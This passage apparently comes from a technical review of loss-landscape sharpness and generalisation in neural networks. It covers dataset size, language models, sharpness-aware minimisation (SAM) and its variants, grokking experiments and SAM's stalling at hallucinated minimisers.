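s_X and s_Y are computed from averages over examples, so λmax does not grow with n, but it does depend on the features and the classes. Multiplying the inputs by 10 increases λmax tenfold in a two-layer network. If each target is a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, s_Y is the share of examples in the largest class. With four layers and s_X = 1, λmax is 0.71 when that share is 10% and 2.38 when it is 50%. The number of nonzero eigenvalues is at most the square of the narrowest layer's width, counting the input and output layers, so with ten classes it is at most 100 for any n.

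Singh and colleagues transformed the images so that they varied equally in every direction, and the formula then matched linear networks trained on 4,000, 7,000 and 10,000 examples. Without the transformation, the predicted effect of class proportions disappeared. With tanh units and transformed images, the prediction held approximately.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that larger training sets lead to higher sharpness. They trained networks with gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so that the step size did not limit λmax. The increase is notable because chance inflates λmax at small n, which on its own would make sharpness fall as n grows.

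A result from Yoo, Song and Yun (2025), in *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example*, helps to explain the disagreement. They define the difficulty Q of a dataset as the squared length of the shortest vector β that fits all the labels exactly, Xβ = y. For a two-layer linear network with one hidden unit and balanced layers, they prove that

λmax ≤ s_X √Q + s_y/√Q,

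where s_y is the average squared label. When Q is large, λmax is close to the first term.

If the inputs vary equally in every direction, Q is s_y/s_X and the bound becomes 2√(s_X s_y), the same as Singh and colleagues' formula for L = 2. Real images vary much less in some directions than in others. Fitting part of a label through a direction with a standard deviation of 0.1 takes a weight ten times as large as fitting it through a direction with a standard deviation of 1, and more examples can require more of these large weights. Yoo and colleagues found that Q increased with n for images and for recorded speech.

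Ordinary gradient descent can hide this effect because λmax tends to stop rising at about 2/η, where η is the step size. Networks trained with the same η on different amounts of data may therefore end with nearly the same λmax.

### Language models

Language models are usually trained on most of their text only once, so the number of tokens (words or word fragments) increases with the number of training steps. The training loss also stays close to the population loss, so sharpness measured in these models is mainly the sharpness of the population loss at the trained parameters.

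Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text. They added Gaussian noise of a fixed size to the weights and measured the rise in perplexity, the exponential of the loss. Models trained on more tokens had lower perplexity before the noise but a larger rise after it. The rise in loss must have grown even faster with the number of tokens, because the same rise in loss adds less perplexity when the starting perplexity is lower. With enough noise, the models trained longest had higher perplexity than those trained on fewer tokens.

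Other measurements also point to sharper minima later in training. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* reports that the region of similar behaviour around a model with 31 million parameters shrank steadily during training. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) finds rising sharpness in models with up to 7 billion parameters. But the trend depends on the direction in which sharpness is measured. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that the loss first sharpened and later flattened considerably along the direction of the training updates.

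The learning rate may account for much of the increase. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) measured the sharpness of five language models at different stages of training by adding noise to saved copies and recording how much their predictions changed. Two of the models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, had trained at a constant learning rate before a final decay. Their sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase, even as they processed more tokens, and rose steeply once the learning rate fell. We would expect this from the 2/η limit, although that limit is for full-batch gradient descent.

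Springer and colleagues reduced the learning rate to zero in every run, so different final learning rates cannot explain their result. But they stretched the same schedule over longer runs, so the models trained on more text also took more steps at low learning rates. Their experiment does not separate these two effects.

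## Experiments that change sharpness on purpose

In the experiments on dataset size, sharpness changed as a by-product. Researchers can also change it deliberately and see whether test error changes too. If two networks start from the same weights and differ only in the strength of a sharpness penalty, any systematic difference in test error must come from the penalty. A correlation between sharpness and test error across trained networks cannot establish causation.

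A penalty on sharpness may also change the size of the weights, the confidence of the predictions or how well the network fits its training data, so a difference in test error need not come from sharpness. A method that lowers both sharpness and test error is therefore only weak evidence that flatness helps. A method that makes networks much flatter without lowering their test error is more informative. In that case, reducing that measure of sharpness was not enough to improve the networks, unless a harmful side effect cancelled the benefit.

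### How SAM works

Most of these experiments use SAM, the method of Foret and colleagues. Each training step has four parts:

1. Compute the gradient g of the loss on a batch at the current parameters θ.
2. Move a distance ρ uphill, to θ + ρg/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient again there, on the same batch.
4. Return to θ and take an ordinary step using the second gradient.

A step needs two gradients, so it costs about twice as much as a step of SGD. To first order in ρ, the second gradient is

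g + ρHg/‖g‖,

which is the gradient of L_n + ρ‖∇L_n‖. SAM therefore penalises steep slopes. Close to a minimum the slope grows in proportion to the curvature, so the penalty favours flat minima.

We can follow this in the toy model with c = 1, where all minima with ab = 2 compute the same function. Let N = √(a² + b²), and suppose ab is slightly above 2. The uphill move leads to a′ = a + ρb/N and b′ = b + ρa/N, where the residual is about ρN. The update then subtracts ηρNb′ from a and ηρNa′ from b. To first order in η, this changes a² − b² by

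−2ηρN(ab′ − ba′) = −2ηρ²(a² − b²).

So SAM slowly evens out the two weights, whereas gradient descent with very small steps leaves a² − b² unchanged. With η = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, this difference halves about every 3,500 steps. Starting near (4, ½), λmax falls from 16.25 towards 4, its value at the flattest minimum. The test loss does not improve, because the function stays the same.

SAM lowered test error in image classification. Foret and colleagues allowed ordinary training up to twice as many epochs to make up for SAM's extra computation. For a wide residual network with basic augmentation, SAM reduced the error from 3.5% to 2.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 18.8% to 16.5% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, it reduced the best error of a 152-layer residual network from 20.3% to 18.4%.

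### Why SAM struggled with language models

SAM never became standard for training language models from scratch. Singh, Mobahi and colleagues found in *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM* (2025) that it usually gave a higher loss on new text than AdamW, the standard optimiser, even though it uses twice as much compute per step.

The explanation starts from the term ρHg/‖g‖ that SAM adds to the gradient. The Hessian H is the sum of a term built from output gradients and a residual term, so SAM can lower sharpness in two ways. It can change the logits (the raw outputs), because with cross-entropy the output-gradient term shrinks whenever the predicted probabilities approach 0 and 1, even if the predictions are wrong. It can also change how the outputs respond to the parameters.

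Singh and colleagues measured the two contributions during training. In vision transformers, they were similar in size for most of training. In language models, the logit contribution was far larger, and the two usually pointed in partly opposite directions. SAM was therefore lowering sharpness in language models mostly through the logits, and overconfidence alone can lower sharpness that way.

Functional-SAM changes one part of SAM's update to remove this route. By the chain rule, a gradient is the product of the outputs' derivatives with respect to the parameters and the loss's derivative with respect to the outputs. SAM computes both factors at the uphill point, while Functional-SAM computes the first there and the second at θ. A further change, called preconditioning, scales the uphill move for each weight the way AdamW scales its steps.

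The table shows results for a model with 24 million parameters trained on web text.

| Method | Loss on new text | λmax | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.69 | 10.6 | 4,898 |
| SAM | 3.71 | 2.7 | 3,325 |
| Preconditioned SAM | 3.66 | 5.6 | 3,183 |
| Preconditioned Functional-SAM | 3.63 | 6.2 | 2,687 |

SAM produced the smallest top eigenvalue and the highest loss. Preconditioned Functional-SAM reached a lower loss than AdamW at every model size tested, though at 1.2 billion parameters the loss fell only from 2.63 to 2.61. Differences between seeds were much smaller than that drop, in about the fourth decimal place.

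These gains provide little evidence about the generalisation gap, because the models saw each batch of text only once. Their training loss was therefore already close to the population loss, and the new method mainly lowered both together. Every method also ran for the same number of steps, so AdamW used half as much computation as the new method. Singh and colleagues say that the method needs to use less computation before it is suitable for deployment.

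### Five ways to change the top eigenvalue

*On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, by Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, describes experiments that changed λmax in several ways and checked whether test accuracy changed with it. Most of the experiments used VGG11, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, but the dropout experiments used a network with two hidden layers on Fashion-MNIST. Kaur et al. trained each network to 99% training accuracy and averaged the main results over three to five seeds.

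| Change | λmax | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate, batches of 100 | falls | rises |
| Higher learning rate, batches of 5,000 | falls | levels off |
| Stronger SAM, batches of 100 | falls | rises |
| Stronger SAM, batches of 5,000 | falls | falls slightly |
| Learning rate and batch size raised together | falls | hardly changes |
| Dropout raised far above 0.2 | falls | falls |
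| Batch normalisation added, high learning rate | similar | rises |

With small batches, the results agree with the flat-minima hypothesis. With large batches, λmax stayed close to 2/η, so a tenfold increase in the learning rate η made it about ten times smaller, but accuracy eventually stopped improving. Kaur and colleagues tested whether λmax matters only once it falls below some threshold. They compared small-batch and large-batch networks with similar λmax, and the small-batch networks were much more accurate.

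SAM also failed with large batches in a 32-layer residual network without batch normalisation. But when Kaur and colleagues added batch normalisation to VGG11, SAM improved accuracy at both batch sizes. Although that result comes from a single seed, it suggests that the failure depends on the architecture as well as the batch size.

Together, the experiments show that reducing λmax is not enough to improve test accuracy. As Kaur and colleagues acknowledge, they do not rule out that other measures of sharpness matter. Theory links SAM with one example per batch to a small Hessian trace, so the small-batch runs may have lowered the trace while the large-batch runs did not.

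### Better networks at sharper minima

In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams and colleagues tested weight decay, data augmentation and SAM with measures that do not change when whole layers are rescaled. One was relative flatness κ, which is larger at sharper minima despite its name. Another was the Fisher–Rao norm, which reflects how strongly the loss responds to scaling all the weights together. For each of ten seeds, every method started from the same weights and saw the data in the same order. The table gives averages for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Calibration error is the average difference between a network's confidence and its accuracy.

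| Training | Test accuracy | Calibration error | Fisher–Rao norm | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.0% | 0.186 | 0.03 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 0.174 | 0.07 | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 0.108 | 0.11 | 75 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 0.077 | 3.9 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 0.014 | 5.6 | 4,971 |

The baseline was the flattest network and the least accurate. Weight decay alone improved calibration but not accuracy. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-100 and in other architectures, but there were exceptions. For example, in a pretrained ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, SAM raised accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7% and lowered the Fisher–Rao norm from 0.48 to 0.43.

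Varying SAM's perturbation radius ρ showed that SAM can improve accuracy whether it makes the minimum sharper or flatter. On CIFAR-10 without augmentation, ρ = 0.0025 gave 73.3% accuracy and a flatter minimum than the baseline, with a sharpness κ of 22. Raising ρ to 0.25 gave 83.5% accuracy and a κ of 4,876. At ρ = 0.5, κ was still 4,156, but accuracy dropped to 62.9%.

Part of the increase in sharpness probably arises because the networks fit the training data less closely. The reported accuracies and gaps imply training accuracies of 100% for the baseline, 97.7% for augmentation with SAM, and 93.3% for SAM with ρ = 0.25. Cross-entropy becomes flatter as a network grows more confident on its training examples, so a network that has not fitted them all tends to look sharper. We would need to compare networks with the same training loss and similar confidence to separate this effect from the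 geometry of the minimum.

Mason-Williams and colleagues trained a small network to separate two concentric circles of points and moved the circles closer together. All 100 seeds reached 100% test accuracy at every distance, but both measures of sharpness rose as the gap narrowed. Greater sharpness here reflected a narrower margin between the classes.

The measures can also disagree. When Mason-Williams and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with completely random labels, the Fisher–Rao norm rose to 283, but κ was only 47. By relative flatness, the network that memorised these labels was far flatter than the augmented network that classified 88.6% of test images correctly.

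### Penalising flat minima

In *grokking*, test accuracy rises long after the network has fitted its training data, so researchers can observe memorisation and generalisation at different times in the same run. In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han and colleagues trained a small transformer on modular arithmetic and found that κ stayed high while the network memorised, then dropped sharply as it began to generalise.

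They then tried to induce the delay by subtracting a multiple of κ from the training loss, which rewards sharp solutions. They tested this on image classifiers and on two pretrained language models fine-tuned to rate the sentiment of film reviews (SST-5). All the networks still reached about 100% training accuracy, and the results were consistent across three seeds.

| Network and data | Usual test accuracy | With sharpness rewarded |
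|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 78% | 60% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet-100 | 42% | 38% |
| TinyBERT, SST-5 | 44% | 38% |
| DistilGPT2, SST-5 | 45% | 37% |

When Han and colleagues removed the reward partway through training, test accuracy rose to about its usual level. On CIFAR-10, κ fell from 2,210 to 1.9. They conclude that relative flatness is necessary for generalisation if the training examples represent the data well and nearby features have the same label.

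However, they also raised the learning rate and turned on weight decay when they removed the reward. Either change can improve test accuracy by itself.

The reward also changes more than the geometry. For one example, Han and colleagues compute κ as

‖W‖² ‖φ‖² (1 − Σ p_c²),

where W holds the weights of the last layer, φ is the vector of features entering it, and p_c is the predicted probability of class c. To keep training stable on CIFAR-10, they fixed ‖φ‖ at 1 and limited ‖W‖ to 50. With ten classes, the last factor is at most 0.9, so κ can never exceed 2,250. The measured value of 2,210 is almost at this limit. The ImageNet-100 network was just as close, with 22,213 out of a possible 22,275.

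The reward had therefore made the networks almost as uncertain as possible, at least in the softened probabilities it uses, and driven the last layer's weights to their maximum size. Either effect could have damaged what the networks learned. The experiment shows that raising κ this way hurts generalisation, but it doesn't show that every sharp minimum generalises badly.

Two of Han and colleagues' variations support the same conclusion. With a reward one tenth as strong, κ stayed high but test accuracy was only slightly below 78%. With ‖W‖ limited to 20, accuracy was about 75%.

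### SAM with and without weight decay

In *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, Harwani used sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) to steer grokking networks toward flatter minima. Harwani trained transformers with one or two layers to add numbers modulo 97 or 113, using 30% of the possible pairs as training data. The experiment covered nine values of SAM's perturbation radius ρ, with five seeds for each setting. A run counted as generalising once its training and validation accuracy both exceeded 99%.

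The table shows the one-layer network on addition modulo 97. None of the 180 runs with SAM alone generalised, nor did any of the 20 runs with no regularisation. Of the 200 runs with weight decay, some of which also used SAM, 198 generalised.

| Training | Runs that generalised | Epochs needed | Final validation accuracy | λmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 0 of 5 | – | 26% | 0.0017 |
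| SAM, ρ = 1.25 | 0 of 5 | – | 34% | 0.00001 |
| Weight decay | 5 of 5 | 11,169 | 99.9% | 0.16 |
| SAM with weight decay, ρ = 1 | 5 of 5 | 2,798 | 100% | 0.73 |

SAM with weight decay generalised in a quarter of the epochs that weight decay alone needed. This fourfold speed-up was the largest, and the best speed-ups in the other three settings were 3.4, 2.0 and 1.6 times. Each SAM step needs two gradients, so even the fourfold speed-up saves only about half the computation.

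In the one-layer networks, SAM with weight decay ended at sharper minima than weight decay alone for nearly every ρ, so a flatter final minimum cannot explain the speed-up there. In the two-layer networks, it ended at much flatter minima, with λmax between about 1.5 and 275, compared with more than 20,000 for weight decay alone. The very low λmax with SAM alone may be partly due to larger outputs, which weight decay would have limited.

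### Equal traces and different norms

To explain why weight decay matters, Harwani uses the same task as Wen and colleagues, in which the label is the product of two input coordinates, and similar two-layer ReLU networks. The memorising network has one hidden unit per training example, and the generalising network has one for each pattern of signs in the first C of the d coordinates. In both, exactly one unit is active on each training example, with an activation of r, which sets the scale of the weights. As in the networks of Wen and colleagues, the trace is the same for both:

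r² + (d + 1)/r².

With d = 30, n = 100, C = 2 and r = 1, the trace is 32 for both networks, but the squared norm is 87,200 for the memorising network and 16 for the generalising one. Weight decay strongly favours the generalising network, while a penalty on the trace favours neither.

Harwani attributes SAM's speed-up to stability. Every nonzero eigenvalue of the memorising network is 32/100, or 0.32, so gradient descent can settle there with a step size of up to 6.25. Harwani uses an approximation in which SAM acts as if a curvature h were h(1 + γh), where γ grows with ρ. With γ = 1, the limit falls to about 4.7, so at step sizes between 4.7 and 6.25 SAM would leave the memorising network while gradient descent would stay.

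But the generalising network is even less stable. About a quarter of the examples share each of its hidden units, and their gradients partly align, which makes λmax at least 1. Gradient descent can settle there only with a step size of at most 2, and SAM only with a smaller one. At equal scale, SAM would therefore leave the generalising network first, so this argument does not explain why training ends at that network.

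### What the grokking experiments dispute

Harwani presents these results as a challenge to Han and colleagues, but the two papers partly concern different questions. The runs with SAM alone show that flatness is not sufficient for generalisation, but Han and colleagues do not claim that it is, since they also require the training examples to be representative.

The disagreement is about whether low sharpness is necessary for generalisation, and the relevant evidence comes from networks that generalised while sharp. The two-layer network on addition modulo 97 generalised in all five runs when trained using SAM with weight decay and ρ = 1.25, although κ was about 8,100. With SAM alone at the same ρ, κ was about 1.7 and validation accuracy was about 30%.

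Harwani's results contradict the claim that flatness is necessary, if "necessary" means that a network must be flatter than others that memorise the same data. A weaker claim, that κ falls within a single run as the network starts to generalise, could still be true. The stronger claim is hard to test without a threshold for flatness, which neither paper gives, and a correction for the network's confidence, which also affects κ.

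### Does gradient noise favour flat minima?

Han and colleagues note that rewarding sharpness hurts much more than rewarding flatness helps. They suggest that SGD already favours flat minima, which would leave little to gain from rewarding flatness. We can check when this is true in an extension of the toy model that we can solve exactly for small step sizes.

When the original model is trained on one fresh example at a time, each step multiplies a² − b² by exactly 1 − η²r², where r is the residual and η is the step size. Label noise keeps r away from zero, so the two weights gradually approach equal magnitude and SGD drifts to the flattest minimum. If the model instead fits a fixed training set exactly, r becomes zero and the drift stops.

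Now give the model two outputs, a₁bx and a₂bx. The first target is 2x plus noise of variance s₁, and the second is only noise, of variance s₂. The population loss is smallest where a₁b = 2 and a₂ = 0. Near such a point, one step changes a₁² + a₂² − b² on average by about

η² [b²(s₁ + s₂) − a₁²s₁].

The drift stops when the bracket is zero, which happens when a₁²/b² = 1 + s₂/s₁. The trace of the Hessian is a₁² + 2b², which is smallest when a₁² = 2b². SGD therefore reaches the flattest minimum only if the two outputs are equally noisy (s₁ = s₂).

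| s₂/s₁ | a₁² | b² | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 5.66 |
| 99 | 20 | 0.2 | 20.4 |

As s₂/s₁ grows beyond 1, SGD settles at increasingly sharp minima. SGD equalises the gradient noise in the two layers, and whether this leads to a flat minimum depends on the labels. The network computes the same function at all these minima, so the differences in sharpness don't affect the population loss.

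### Where SAM can stall

SAM often performs worse when ρ is large. Park, Jang and colleagues (2025) identify one possible reason in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Can Hallucinate Minimizers*. SAM stops moving when the gradient at the uphill point is zero, even if the gradient at the current parameters is not.

For example, the loss 1 − cos θ has minima at 0 and 2π and a maximum at π. At θ = 2.28 the slope is 0.76, so SAM with ρ = 4 computes its gradient 4 units uphill, at θ = 6.28. This point is past the maximum and at the minimum 2π, where the gradient is zero. SAM's update is therefore zero, and it stays at θ = 2.28, where the loss is 1.65. If θ is moved slightly, SAM returns it to 2.28.

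Park and colleagues call such points hallucinated minimisers. They prove that any smooth loss with a global minimum and an isolated local maximum has them for some range of ρ, which includes values at least as large as the distance between those two points. Convex losses cannot have hallucinated minimisers, because moving uphill from a point with a nonzero gradient always raises a convex loss and so cannot lead to a minimum. Schliserman and colleagues showed that SAM can also do harm in convex problems, so that harm must have another cause.

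The problem also occurs in neural networks. Park and colleagues used SAM to train a two-layer tanh network on handwritten digits, with the full training set at every step and a radius of ρ = 1.8. SAM stopped at a point where the gradient had length 0.063, while the gradient at the uphill point had length 5 × 10⁻⁹. They also ran 80 seeds at each of four radii. At ρ = 1.0 every run reached nearly zero training loss, but at larger radii many runs got stuck at a positive loss and lost much of their test accuracy.

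Using ordinary gradient descent for the first 10% of training prevented this. By the time SAM started, the network had left the high-loss region, where hallucinated minimisers are more likely.

These radii are much larger than the default of 0.05, so the effect probably matters little in well-tuned training. When Park and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 with ordinary mini-batches, accuracy was highest at ρ = 0.3 with or without the early phase of SGD. At that radius, starting with SGD raised accuracy only from 77.05% to 77.49%.
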